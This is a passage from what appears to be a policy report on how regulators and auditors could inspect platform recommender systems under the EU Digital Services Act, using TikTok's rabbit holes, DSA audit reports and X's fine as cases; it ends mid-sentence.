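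The auditor could use the same accounts to test the "not interested" button. Martin reports that, according to the Commission, the button stops working after a while and refreshing the feed helps only briefly. The auditor could press the button on half of the accounts with 20 engagements, continue the same viewing pattern on all of them and measure *p*ₖ each day. If *p*ₖ fell from 30% to 12% on the accounts where the button was pressed, then returned to 27% within three days, the auditor would have good evidence that the button's effect does not last. Testing dispersion this way is harder, because an outsider can't switch it off and may not know which accounts have it.

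Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026) cites the organisation's research on TikTok's rabbit holes, most recently in France in October 2025. An auditor needs TikTok's records to learn how many people are in a rabbit hole.

### What logs can add, and how they mislead

Platform logs would let an auditor calculate *p*ₖ for real teenagers and find those with the most repetitive feeds. The findings of one such review are public. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes a confidential TikTok document on the account of Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok's reviewers found that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, 73% of them on themes of sadness or personal struggle, or roughly 390 such videos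 a day. About 10% of the videos broke TikTok's rules, so most of the repetition came from videos it allowed.

An auditor could still misread *p*ₖ from logs, since people who engage with many sad videos differ from people who engage with none. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of users always receive 5% sad videos and the other half always receive 35%. Everyone watches each sad video to the end, and the auditor counts these engagements over the last ten videos. Nearly all users with no engagements will belong to the 5% group, so p₀ will be about 6%. Nearly all users with five will belong to the 35% group, so p₅ will be about 35%. The logs would appear to show a steep rabbit hole, even though engagement has no effect on anyone's feed.

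The auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing randomly chosen groups, and TikTok had such groups. According to Reddick, TikTok made changes to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of users, including Nasca. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, puts the group at 15 million Americans and reports that TikTok wanted to measure the effect on engagement. The same comparison could also have shown whether the safeguard reduced repetition. Suppose p₂₀ was 50% in the control group and 30% among everyone else. The safeguard would have cut repetition by 20 percentage points, but 30% of the feed would still have been on the theme, and a regulator would have to decide whether that was effective enough.

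Two US senators objected to TikTok's experiment and asked why it had included minors. TikTok could have learned much the same by introducing the safeguard to randomly chosen groups a few weeks apart, which would have left nobody without it for long. An auditor who needs evidence about whether a safeguard works should first ask for the results of experiments the platform has already run.

### Reading the dispersion rule

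Source code and settings could reveal the tolerance that TikTok doesn't disclose. For example, the auditor might find a rule that at most 10% of the recommended videos may be on the theme. But the rule would only limit videos that TikTok's software classifies under that theme.

Suppose half of a heavily engaged user's feed would be sad videos without the rule, and the software recognises 60% of them. Recognised sad videos would then make up 30% of the feed and unrecognised ones 20%. The rule would cut the recognised videos to 10% of the feed but leave the unrecognised ones in place, so sad videos would still make up 30% of the feed even if every replacement were on another subject. TikTok would measure 10% if it checked the result with the same software. Someone who read the code would also conclude that the limit was 10%, but test accounts and human reviewers could find the true figure.

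Company documents can explain why a safeguard is weak. Chapman and Steinberg describe documents from US lawsuits showing that TikTok's leadership initially allowed new screen-time tools only if they reduced use of the app by no more than 5%. No analysis of the ranker would have revealed that condition. Chapman and Steinberg also found that the documents released by February 2026 contained little about the risks of the recommender itself.

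### Looking inside the ranker

TikTok has not released its ranker, and no auditor is publicly known to have used a feature dictionary, probe or ablation on it. These methods would mainly help explain *p*ₖ, since auditors can already estimate it from test accounts and logs.

A feature dictionary might contain a feature that responds to lonely people talking to the camera. The auditor could list the videos that activate it most, remove those that TikTok's software already recognises and ask people to review the rest. This could help find the 20% of the feed that dispersion misses in the example. The reviewers would have to exclude videos about recovery, which may have much the same audience.

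The dictionary could also suggest why the rabbit hole starts. Suppose the feature is active in some users who have never engaged with a sad video but listen to sad music late at night. If p₀ is 7% for them and 2% for users in general, the feed may be responding to signs of low mood, but the dictionary can't rule out an ordinary overlap between the audiences for sad music and sad videos.

A probe trained on volunteers who have answered a depression questionnaire would test the first explanation more directly. The auditor should train and test the probe only on people with *k* = 0, because otherwise it could succeed just by detecting that they had watched sad videos. If its AUC is 68%, compared with 50% for guessing, the model encodes something related to distress before any engagement with the theme, but the ranking may not use it.

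To find out, the auditor could ablate the probe's direction and replay stored requests. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Change to the model | Distressed users with no engagements (p₀) | Users with 20 engagements (p₂₀) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 30% |
| Remove the distress direction | 3% | 29% |
| Remove a random direction of the same size | 7% | 30% |

According to these figures, signs of distress help start the rabbit hole, but earlier viewing keeps it going. So besides limiting repetition, TikTok might need to stop the ranker from using the distress signal and check that this doesn't also remove videos that help people.

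Ablation could also clarify one of the Commission's demands. "Viewing time" can influence a feed in at least two ways: the ranking formula may reward videos that the model expects someone to watch for a long time, and the model may use past viewing times to work out what the person likes. TikTok could switch off one and keep the other. Replayed requests might give these invented values of p₂₀:

| | Model uses past viewing times | Model doesn't use them |
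|---|---|---|
| Formula rewards expected viewing time | 30% | 22% |
| Formula doesn't reward it | 25% | 9% |

Switching off the reward for viewing time lowers p₂₀ by 5 points and withholding past viewing times lowers it by 8, but doing both lowers it by 21. In this example, each route partly makes up for the loss of the other. If TikTok changed only the formula, it could say that it no longer rewarded viewing time, but most of the rabbit hole would remain.

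The auditor would still have to confirm such a result in a live experiment, because a replay can't show how a rabbit hole develops over days.

### Which method can establish what

The table compares the methods on this one risk.

| Method | Exposure | Cause within the system | Effectiveness of mitigation | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Yes, for scripted users | Show that engagement changes the feed, but not how | Yes, for controls that users can operate | No |
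| Platform logs | Yes, for real users | Suggestive only | Weak before-and-after evidence | No, unless linked to data on well-being |
| Code and settings | No | Yes, for written rules and ranking weights | Show the intended limit | No |
| Feature dictionary | No | Suggests explanations | Can help find videos a filter misses | No |
| Probe | No | Shows what the model encodes, but not what it uses | Can check whether a trait remains readable | No |
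| Ablation with replayed requests | No | Yes, for the parts tested | Predicts the first effect of a change | No |
| Live experiment | Yes, for each group | Yes, for parts that engineers can switch off | Yes | Only if researchers also measure well-being |
| Studies of users | Partly, from donated data or memory | No | Only alongside an experiment | Yes, if well designed |

The two findings against TikTok depend mainly on the exposure and mitigation columns, and on documents showing what the company had analysed. That may explain why the Commission could reach them without the algorithm. The three internal methods contribute mostly to the cause column, which matters more once TikTok has to choose a remedy or prove that one will work.

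### Why no model contains the harm

Harm is the difference between how people fare with a repetitive feed and how the same people would have fared with another:

harm = average of (well-being with the other feed − well-being with the repetitive feed)

A recommender contains neither quantity. It learns from actions such as watching and liking. A sad video watched to the end looks the same in its training data whether it comforted the viewer or made them feel worse. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie points out that people also like or share videos to draw attention to an issue, not because they want more of them.

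Even with a probe that detected distress perfectly, an auditor would know who was distressed while watching but not whether the videos had contributed, because distressed people may also seek out such videos. Logs have the same limitation. The review of Nasca's account records what he watched in detail, but it can't show what would have happened with a different feed.

TikTok's staff also needed outside evidence to show harm. Chapman and Steinberg report that the company classed use of more than six hours a day as "objective harmful usage" and noted that this was the 99th percentile of use. The percentile shows that such use is rare, but not that it is harmful. An internal strategy paper relied on studies of people for the link to depression.

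The best evidence would come from an experiment in which some volunteers receive a less repetitive feed and everyone reports their mood over several weeks. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting an average difference of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people per group. But if repetition lowers well-being by 0.5 standard deviations in only 2% of users, the average difference is 0.01, and detecting it would take about 160,000 people per group. Researchers would do better to recruit vulnerable people directly, with clinical support, and to reduce the repetition in their feeds, never increase it.

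A regulator doesn't have to wait for that experiment, because Article 34 covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. TikTok accepts in its report that repeated exposure may harm well-being, and the Commission had psychologists and psychiatrists assess the videos. This evidence supports a finding that TikTok should have studied and reduced the risk, but it can't show how many people the feed has harmed.

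### The same table applied to an election

Most of the table also applies to risks to civic discourse. Romania's constitutional court annulled an election after local groups accused TikTok of amplifying content that favoured the candidate Călin Georgescu and an intelligence brief alleged cyberattacks and influence operations. According to the digital rights group EFF, the Commission then opened an investigation that covers the risk of coordinated manipulation of TikTok's recommender.

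How often one user sees a candidate is a poor measure here, since a candidate can gain from appearing once in each of a million feeds. The auditor would need logs to measure the candidate's share of political videos across all voters' feeds. There is also no agreed view of what that share should be, whereas most people would accept that a distressed teenager should receive fewer sad videos.

The cause may be partly outside the system. A ranker that works as its engineers intended will still promote a candidate if thousands of fake accounts like his videos. An auditor could replay requests without the suspicious likes and see how far his share of recommendations falls, but would need account records and perhaps intelligence work to find out who was behind the likes. Platforms' own reports may not help much, because Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress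 in how the reports published in November 2025 handled risks to civic discourse and elections.

Harm is even harder to establish for elections than for mental health. Surveys and experiments can estimate how a feed changes people's opinions, but the harm may be a changed election result, and no one can rerun the vote without the feed to check.

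## Who could carry out such audits

TikTok's auditor had the right to examine the For You feed two years before the Commission announced its finding about rabbit holes. The accounting firm KPMG carried out TikTok's first DSA audit in 2024, but gave no conclusion on whether the company had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks, because the Commission was already investigating those duties. For the same reason, EY (Ernst & Young) gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations. The firms argue that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in the DSA that allows auditors to skip a duty because the Commission is investigating it, and points out that these are the duties where a second opinion would matter most.

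### What the auditors tested

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*), and they mostly followed financial auditing practice. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the techniques in the international standard that the firms used: reading records, watching staff carry out a procedure, asking questions, getting confirmation from third parties, and repeating a procedure to check that it works. These techniques suit a company's ledger, which works the same way from day to day unless someone changes it, but a recommender may start to behave differently without anyone changing it.

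Peter Chapman's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, written for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compares the information about recommenders in the first reports. It covers the duties to explain the main parameters and to offer users a choice (Articles 27 and 38).

| Platform | Auditor | Main checks on the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | EY | Questioned managers, read Meta's description of the system and looked at one sample change |
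| YouTube | EY | Read model documentation and code; compared recommendations before and after changing the settings |
| Pinterest | EY | Read model documentation and code to check what happens when a user opts out of profiling |
| Snapchat | EY | Read documentation and code; checked that Snap had tested and approved a sample of systems |
| TikTok | KPMG | Had staff walk through the system; checked the design and working of user options |
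| X | FTI Consulting | Read public and internal documents; cut back its planned tests |

So auditors have already read some recommender code. None of these descriptions mentions a trained model's weights or activations, although the confidential versions of the reports may contain more detail.

Chapman considers the YouTube check the most robust, since EY looked at "recommender system outputs before and after modifying the options". But EY gave no figure for how much the outputs changed. Its statement would be true even if switching off personalisation moved only one video in fifty. EY also wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" YouTube's sorting of minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure.

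Elsewhere in the YouTube report, EY declined to give "any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithms. Holznagel calls this a white flag, and found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn. EY's positive conclusion about YouTube's recommender covered only the documentation and the settings menu, which a reader could easily miss.

Some of the gaps had nothing to do with access. Campaigners had complained that when users switched off profiling on Facebook and Instagram, it didn't stay off. Anyone with a phone could check this, but EY didn't mention the issue in its reports. EY's contract with Meta also ruled out opinions on legal interpretation, so EY judged Meta largely by definitions that Meta had supplied.

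KPMG was more candid about the limits of its TikTok audit. It found that the user options did change the recommendations, but said it could not show that they had done so throughout the audit period, because it lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommenders. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones for claims that were no better supported. This could give platforms a reason to choose auditors who are less open about what they cannot verify.

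### The later rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the 23 reports published in late 2025. KPMG audits some of these companies, so it is not a neutral source, but anyone can check its counts against the public reports. For the recommender duties in Articles 27 and 38, the share of negative conclusions fell from 13–25%, depending on the duty, to zero. Platforms had improved their descriptions of the main parameters, though many still said too little about how they weight them. Only some auditors listed the test they had used for each duty.

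Results were worse for systemic risk. 32% of services received a plain positive conclusion on identifying their risks, and 30% received one on reducing them. Auditors reached no conclusion for another 17–18%.

The firms did give negative overall opinions to 19 of the 23 services that hired them, though one negative conclusion on a single duty is enough for that. The highest failure rate, 43%, was on Article 16(5), which requires a platform to promptly tell people who report illegal content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision. An auditor can test that by pulling a sample of reports and counting the late or missing replies. Auditors have no equally simple test for a ranker, which probably explains part of the difference.

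By 1 December 2026, some of the third round's reports had not appeared. Scott and Jahangir found that child safety dominated the published reports, and that most companies now compare their practices with the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, which also cover recommender systems. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the KPMG journal Compact, predicted that auditors would use the guidelines as a benchmark, although they aren't binding. The guidelines could make it easier for an auditor to disagree with a client. FTI, for example, rejected Pornhub's argument that age checks across the whole site would drive people to less safe alternatives, and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

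The reports also arrive late. The Google Play report (Google, 2025) covers June 2024 to May 2025, and the second round of reports came out in late November 2025. If Google had changed a recommender at the start of June 2024, the public would have waited nearly 18 months for the auditor's view.

### Can a platform's own auditor be independent?

Each platform chooses and pays its auditor. Google wrote in its 2025 response to its audits that it "again appointed" EY for all five of its designated services. Albert found that, of the 19 companies and services with two rounds of reports, only AliExpress and X had changed auditors.

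X's change of auditor is more troubling. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk, even though the Commission was investigating X. It found basic gaps in X's assessment of how its recommender affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions on duties under investigation, and BDO withheld them. By KPMG's count, every conclusion BDO did reach was positive or positive with comments. X may have improved, and it may have had other reasons to change firms. Albert asks whether platforms have already captured the audit system. He adds that the UK regulator had just fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence in a case unrelated to X.

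Under Article 37(3) of the DSA, an auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or the year after the audit. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the same auditor may not audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules guard against auditors getting too close to a client, but they would not have stopped X from replacing an auditor it found too critical.

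The problem would get worse if auditors began to inspect models, because a platform with something to hide would have good reason to avoid the firm best at inspecting them. A fixed term of, say, three years, which a platform could end early only with the Commission's approval, would deal with the problem. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating firms, state-funded audit bodies and adversarial audits as other options that policymakers have overlooked.

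The fear that weak audits give platforms cover is therefore justified for recommenders, but the audit reports still have some use because they disclose the benchmarks that platforms set themselves. Holznagel learned from one report that Facebook considers it "timely" to handle a complaint within 72 hours. If a report similarly disclosed how much repetition TikTok tolerates, outsiders could test whether its recommender stays within that limit.

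### What public bodies have

In the EU, only the Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duties against the largest platforms. The national coordinators mainly supervise smaller services, help with investigations and decide on researchers' requests for data. The Commission's technical arm is the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which opened in Seville in 2023 as part of the Commission's in-house research service. Its researchers, led by Cecilia Panigutti, have published a review of methods for auditing platforms. According to Solarova and colleagues' summary, audits still depend on indirect testing because auditors can't see the platforms' internal systems.

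The Commission's enforcement unit is small for the job. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission ramping up digital platform enforcement*, reported that the unit had about 81 staff in 2024 and wanted to hire 60 more, including lawyers and policy officers. KPMG counted 25 services that had to be audited in 2025, or about three officials for each. According to Steve Peers's online summary of the *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list in August 2026. Even with all 60 recruits, the unit would have only about five officials per service, most of them not machine-learning specialists.

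Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Platforms pay for this supervision through a yearly fee, which the European Commission accounts for in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). *Politico*, as quoted by the digital rights campaigner Jan Penfrat, reported that enforcement in 2025 cost about €15 million less than planned, including €8 million less for staff. Penfrat concludes that the Commission is struggling to hire. At an assumed €130,000 per person per year, €8 million would have paid for about 60 people, roughly the number the Commission had set out to recruit.

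### What an internal inspection would demand

Nobody has published the cost of inspecting a live ranker, so any figure is a guess. The table shows what one inspection might involve if it covered a single risk, such as whether a video feed responds to signs of distress.

| Need | Assumption | Rough amount |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Five people for six months | 2.5 person-years |
| Stored activations | One million user histories, 100 posts scored for each, 1,024 two-byte numbers per post | 205 gigabytes per layer |
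| Feature dictionaries | Five ordinary and five partly random, at 12 hours each on one graphics processor | 120 processor-hours per layer |
| Users with known traits | 200 people with a condition that affects 2% of users; one in seven of those invited takes part | 70,000 invitations |
| Video review | 20,000 videos, two reviewers, two minutes each | 1,300 hours |

Computing would be a small part of the cost. At €3 an hour, the dictionaries for a 12-layer model would cost about €4,300, while the specialists would cost €325,000 at the salary assumed above, and paying each of the 10,000 survey participants €10 would add €100,000. The 12-hour figure comes from Korznikov and colleagues' work on language models, and a ranker might take longer, but even ten times the computing would cost less than the survey. Recording the activations wouldn't strain the platform, because 100 million scored posts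 correspond to 50,000 requests if a feed scores 2,000 candidates per request.

Finding the specialists would be harder. The team would need someone who can alter the platform's serving code to record activations, someone who has trained probes and dictionaries and knows how their results can be misleading, a statistician, and a psychologist who can tell a recovery diary from encouragement to self-harm. The platform would also have to lend engineers. FTI had to reduce its ordinary tests at X, which were much less demanding, because the experts it had counted on were not available.

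Each time a platform trains a new model, the auditor has to record new activations and refit the probes and dictionaries. The survey answers last longer, though a respondent's distress may pass within months, and the videos go out of date fastest.

An auditor could limit how often the full inspection is repeated by running a fixed set of test histories through every new version of the model. If the gap between the predictions for distressed users and other users stayed about the same, the auditor could wait until the next yearly audit. A sharp increase in the gap would call for a full inspection. This check is fairly crude, since a model can reach the same predictions in a different way, but KPMG had nothing like it at TikTok.

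### How much AI tools help

The clearest case is the code audit of X. Bekavac and Mayer write that such audits had long been "close to infeasible", but the two of them completed one with Claude's help. Their backwards walk through the code also meant that they didn't have to read most of it.

Language models also save time naming a dictionary's features. A person who spends five minutes on each feature would need about 85 hours to name 1,024 of them, and a model can do it in far less. The auditor still has to check the names for mistakes.

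Scott and Jahangir's outlet, Tech Policy Press, made a simpler use of AI by building a public library of DSA reports that AI assistants can search, with a page reference for each passage. The library should make it much easier to see whether an auditor has repeated last year's wording. But the search matches exact words, so it can miss a passage that uses a different term, and the software makes some errors when it extracts text from tables and scans.

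All three tools cut the cost of reading and sorting. The larger expenses in the table are for people who agree to answer questions about their mental health and specialists who can judge whether a result is real. There is no documented case of AI replacing either group in a recommender audit.

### Who should do the work

Commercial auditors have the best routine access. They visit every year, they may ask for a test environment, and some already read model code. But the platform picks them, and confidentiality agreements may prevent them from explaining their methods, which would stop other specialists from correcting their mistakes. They also apply different standards. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight reports on the duty to let influencers label paid content. Every platform passed, although the auditors understood the duty differently and some checked much less carefully than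 others.

Academic researchers developed most of the methods that an internal inspection would use, and publish their work for others to criticise. Under Article 40 they must be independent of commercial interests. But they have no clear right to access a trained model, and by September 2026 regulators had not approved any of their requests for non-public data, so they can't be relied on for a yearly check.

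A public laboratory, most naturally an enlarged version of the centre in Seville, could use the Commission's powers to get access to the model. It could also run the same test on TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, which no auditor chosen by one platform can do. Meßmer and Degeling argued in 2023 that regulators would need their own expertise to deal with for-profit auditors, and the first audit reports support their argument. But the laboratory would belong to the Commission, which also prosecutes the platforms and which Albert describes as slow and cautious on systemic risk, partly for fear of a backlash from Washington.

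The most sensible arrangement is for the laboratory to design the tests, outside researchers to review them before use, and the commercial auditors to run them each year on the platform's machines. The auditors would confirm that the copy being tested matches the live model and send the full results to the laboratory. A platform would gain little by choosing a lenient auditor, because the auditor would no longer decide what to test. Under Article 44 of the DSA, the Commission must already support voluntary standards for these audits, so work could begin without a new law.

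A good first audit would test the option to switch off profiling. Solarova and colleagues doubt that current methods can show whether this option ends profiling or only reduces it. An auditor with access to the ranker could take two users with the same language and location but different viewing histories, switch profiling off for both, and score the same thousand videos for each. If the scores differ, information about the users is still reaching the model, and recording the activations would show where it enters. The test requires no survey or feature dictionary, and a small team could repeat it every time the platform changes the model.

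## How platforms resist inspection and how regulators can respond

An auditor can't run even the small profiling test unless the platform gives access to its ranker. The best guide to how a platform might resist is X's dispute with the European Commission over access to public posts, which are much less sensitive than a ranker. The *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X €120 million, addresses X's objections one by one and rejects nearly all of them. Some of those objections would be stronger against a request for a trained model.

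### The objections and the legal answers

X argued that outsiders could gain commercial or strategic advantages even from public data, and cited the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. The Commission replied that X sells the same data. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) puts the price at $5,000 or more a month. The Commission's reply wouldn't work for a ranker, because platforms don't sell theirs, and a rival who obtained the weights would save the cost of training them.

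EU law protects a ranker's secrets by restricting who may see them and how those people may use them. Article 84 of the DSA binds the Commission's staff and outside experts to professional secrecy, and Article 37 binds auditors even after the audit ends. The Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place any EU rule that requires a company to disclose information to an authority in the public interest.

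A court order against Amazon helps show how judges might weigh these interests. Amazon asked the EU courts to suspend its duty to publish an archive of advertisements, saying it would reveal confidential information. In March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious harm, but refused the request because the public interest in applying the DSA was greater. The European Commission cites this order against X. Giving information to an auditor bound to secrecy would be a much smaller disclosure than Amazon's, because Amazon had to show its archive to everyone, including competitors.

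X warned that people posing as researchers might pass data to hostile governments that wanted to manipulate an election. The Commission answered that a hostile government could simply buy the data, and that X could reject any applicant it had good reason to suspect. With a ranker, the main security risk is that someone steals the model's weights. A platform can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on its own machines and letting the auditor run tests there. But anyone who can query a model without limit can train a rough copy on its outputs, so a platform could reasonably ask to limit and record an auditor's queries.

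Users' privacy is probably the most serious objection to internal inspection, because a feature dictionary that finds distressed teenagers could be used to harm them. X also raised privacy, but the Commission found that only a small share of X's rejections had explicitly mentioned privacy, security or confidentiality. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data when a law obliges it to, although health data needs a further legal ground. An auditor can address much of the concern by using histories without names and reporting only group totals. Some probes would still need volunteers who consent to the use of their health data, even if the auditor is bound by professional secrecy.

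X also argued that scraping, the automatic copying of pages, leads to fake accounts and spam. Spammers would want to know which posts a ranker demotes. This is a good reason not to publish every threshold, and Article 42 lets platforms remove information from public reports if it would make the service less secure. But the risk of spam doesn't justify withholding the thresholds from a regulator.

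X said that scrapers send "millions or even billions of requests" and strain its servers. The Commission replied that few researchers qualify and that X may block everyone else. Model inspection would put little load on the servers, because it needs only a tiny fraction of the scoring that a large platform does every day. The burden on engineers' time would be more substantial, and a platform could fairly ask an auditor to plan the tests to reduce it.

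### How a platform can contest a request

When a regulator sends a platform a vetted researcher's request, the platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it lacks the data or that access would endanger security or confidential information. It cannot object that the request is too expensive to meet. The platform must also propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide. For example, if TikTok objected to handing over user embeddings, it might have to offer researchers a secure room to analyse them in. According to a recital, commercial interests should not be a reason to refuse data that the research needs.

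The Commission can begin with a simple request for information. A platform may decline to answer, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. If the Commission issues a binding decision instead, the platform can challenge it at the EU's General Court, but must comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the decision. Refusing an inspection can cost a platform up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, those limits are €100 million and about €1.4 million a day.

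An independent auditor can't impose any of this. If a platform refuses a test, the auditor can only record the refusal, and perhaps withhold a conclusion or give a negative one. An auditor who needs access to the ranker therefore depends on a regulator's willingness to treat the refusal as a breach.

### The fine on X and what followed

A third of X's fine, €40 million, was for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The rest concerned its blue checkmarks and advertising archive. X approved no applications from researchers before 26 January 2024, and by May it had approved 4.7% of them. Marsh and Seiling note that X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time.

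X's advertising archive shows how a platform can provide access and still make it nearly useless. Fabbri (2026) reports in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the search tool checked for updates exactly 100 times, at two-second intervals, before it delivered a report, so the user waited three minutes and 20 seconds even if the report was empty. A platform could build the same kind of delay into a test environment for its ranker, and an auditor who had planned a million queries would probably finish no more than a few thousand.

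X's first proposed remedies were inadequate, according to *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026). In July 2026 the European Commission accepted a revised plan, although the board of national regulators had advised in June that it was still insufficient. X will give eligible researchers free access to data and stop prohibiting them from scraping, according to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026). It has until about mid-January 2027 to make these changes and must then submit an external audit of them.

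Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, warn that this audit will mean little if it only confirms that X has an application form and a fee waiver. They want the auditor to compare the data researchers receive with what users see.

### Data access at Meta and TikTok

On 24 October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Neither case is known to have ended. When the Commission reviewed its enforcement of data access in May 2026, it listed the decision against X but none against Meta or TikTok.

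Bekavac and Palmieri have since measured how much Meta's and TikTok's official research tools leave out. They used test accounts to record everything that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's For You feed sent to users' devices during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. They then searched for the same posts with the official tools.

| | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Posts missing from the tool | 49% were by accounts too small to qualify | 18–23% became unavailable within weeks |
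| Details about each post sent to the user's device | 236 | 186 |
| Details available to researchers | 100 | 32 |

The missing details include labels showing whether the platform had moderated or demoted a post. Bekavac and Palmieri conclude that researchers learn mostly about how people use the platforms and very little about how the platforms work. Bekavac and Palmieri could measure these gaps only because they had collected the feeds without relying on either company.

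### The investigation of X's recommender

The European Commission's investigation of X, opened in December 2023, covered systemic risk from the start, but the fine dealt with only three narrower duties. On 26 January 2026, the Commission extended the risk case to X's management of its recommender, including the switch to a ranker based on Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also opened a separate investigation of the Grok chatbot, which had produced sexualised images of real people. No decision on the recommender is known to have followed.

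As far as public information shows, the Commission has not used its power under Article 72 to order access to a platform's trained ranking model. It came closest in January 2025, when it asked X for internal documents about its recommender and access to some technical interfaces, and ordered X to keep records of future changes to its algorithms. When it fined X, it relied on information requests, interviews and its own tests of the website. It also reached its preliminary findings on TikTok's feed without access to the algorithm.

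French prosecutors have gone further, in a criminal investigation separate from the DSA. In July 2025 X said the prosecutors had asked for its recommendation algorithm and live data on all posts, and that it had refused. Its main complaint was that the experts it expected to do the analysis were biased against X. Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. A regulator that wants to inspect a ranker can expect the same attack on its experts, and could partly prevent it by publishing how it chose them.

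### Court cases

X has asked the General Court to annul the fine. The case was still pending on 25 September 2026, when *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department had applied to support X. No judgment is known to have followed. X complains, among other things, that the Commission limited its access to the evidence. In *Text of EU's X decision sheds light on ‘rigid’ evidence rules*, Brandstätter and Hirst (2026) expect the EU's judges to examine those limits and other companies to raise the same complaint.

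In February 2026 a Berlin appeal court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, free access to public data for a study of the Hungarian election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written by members of the winning side, reports that X called the organisation an activist group and criticised its data protection measures without saying what was wrong with them. The court accepted the measures and held that researchers can sue where they are based, so they needn't sue in Ireland. The ruling doesn't bind other German courts or cover non-public data such as embeddings.

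Meta lost a Dutch case about the option to see a feed without profiling. Fabbri reports that Meta gave the court no technical explanation for the design of its interface, and on appeal it withdrew its objections to changing the interface. A company may prefer to concede if defending its system would require explaining it.

TikTok has promised to contest the Commission's February 2026 findings on addictive design "through every means available to us" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The findings are preliminary, so TikTok has no final decision to challenge in court yet.

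### Pressure from Washington

The Justice Department's intervention is part of a wider American campaign against the DSA. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026) describes the law as a weapon that the Commission uses to censor speech. The committee's investigation included ordering ten technology companies to hand over their communications with foreign governments, including the Commission. *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the committee published the full decision against X in January 2026, before the Commission had published its own version. The Commission published its version in May.

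EU law can bind the Commission, its experts and the auditor to secrecy, but it can't stop Congress from demanding an American company's copy of the audit documents. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues write that the committee published documents naming European disinformation researchers, and that the US has imposed sanctions on some people and organisations involved in DSA enforcement. Outside experts might hesitate to put their names to an inspection of X's or Meta's ranker. The Commission could leave their names out of the documents it sends to the company, but the company would then object that it can't question their independence.

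The Commission has continued enforcement despite the pressure, making preliminary findings against both Meta and TikTok in 2026. After the Justice Department's move, a Commission spokesman said that "nothing will change because of a DSA case". The pressure may still affect which cases the Commission chooses and how quickly it pursues them, but outsiders can't easily observe either effect.

### Checking that the inspected model is the live one

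Even if a platform agrees to open its ranker, the auditor may not see the system that users get. A system can behave differently during an audit, as Volkswagen's diesel engines did in emissions tests. The auditor could also receive the wrong model by accident, because platforms run several versions at once and retrain them often. Four kinds of check can help, though there is no public example of a regulator using any of them on a large platform's live ranker.

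To make a cryptographic commitment, the platform puts the model's weights, code and settings through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. It gives the regulator the fingerprint on the day the model goes live. Months later, the auditor calculates the fingerprint of the copy they receive. If anyone has changed even one weight, the two fingerprints won't match.

Fingerprinting a model takes very little computation. At a gigabyte a second, a machine could fingerprint a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. But some recommenders change almost constantly, which makes fingerprinting harder. Monolith, a system ByteDance engineers described in 2022, sends updated embeddings to the live service within minutes. A platform that updated its embeddings every five minutes would produce 288 versions a day, so it would need to fingerprint only the parts that had changed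 and keep enough of them to rebuild any version the auditor asked for. A fingerprint also can't show that the model was ever used to rank anyone's feed.

**Replaying logged requests.** The auditor picks past requests at random, runs the inspected model on the inputs the platform stored, and compares the scores with those in the log. If the platform used a different model for a fraction *f* of requests, the chance that *n* replays will all miss it is:

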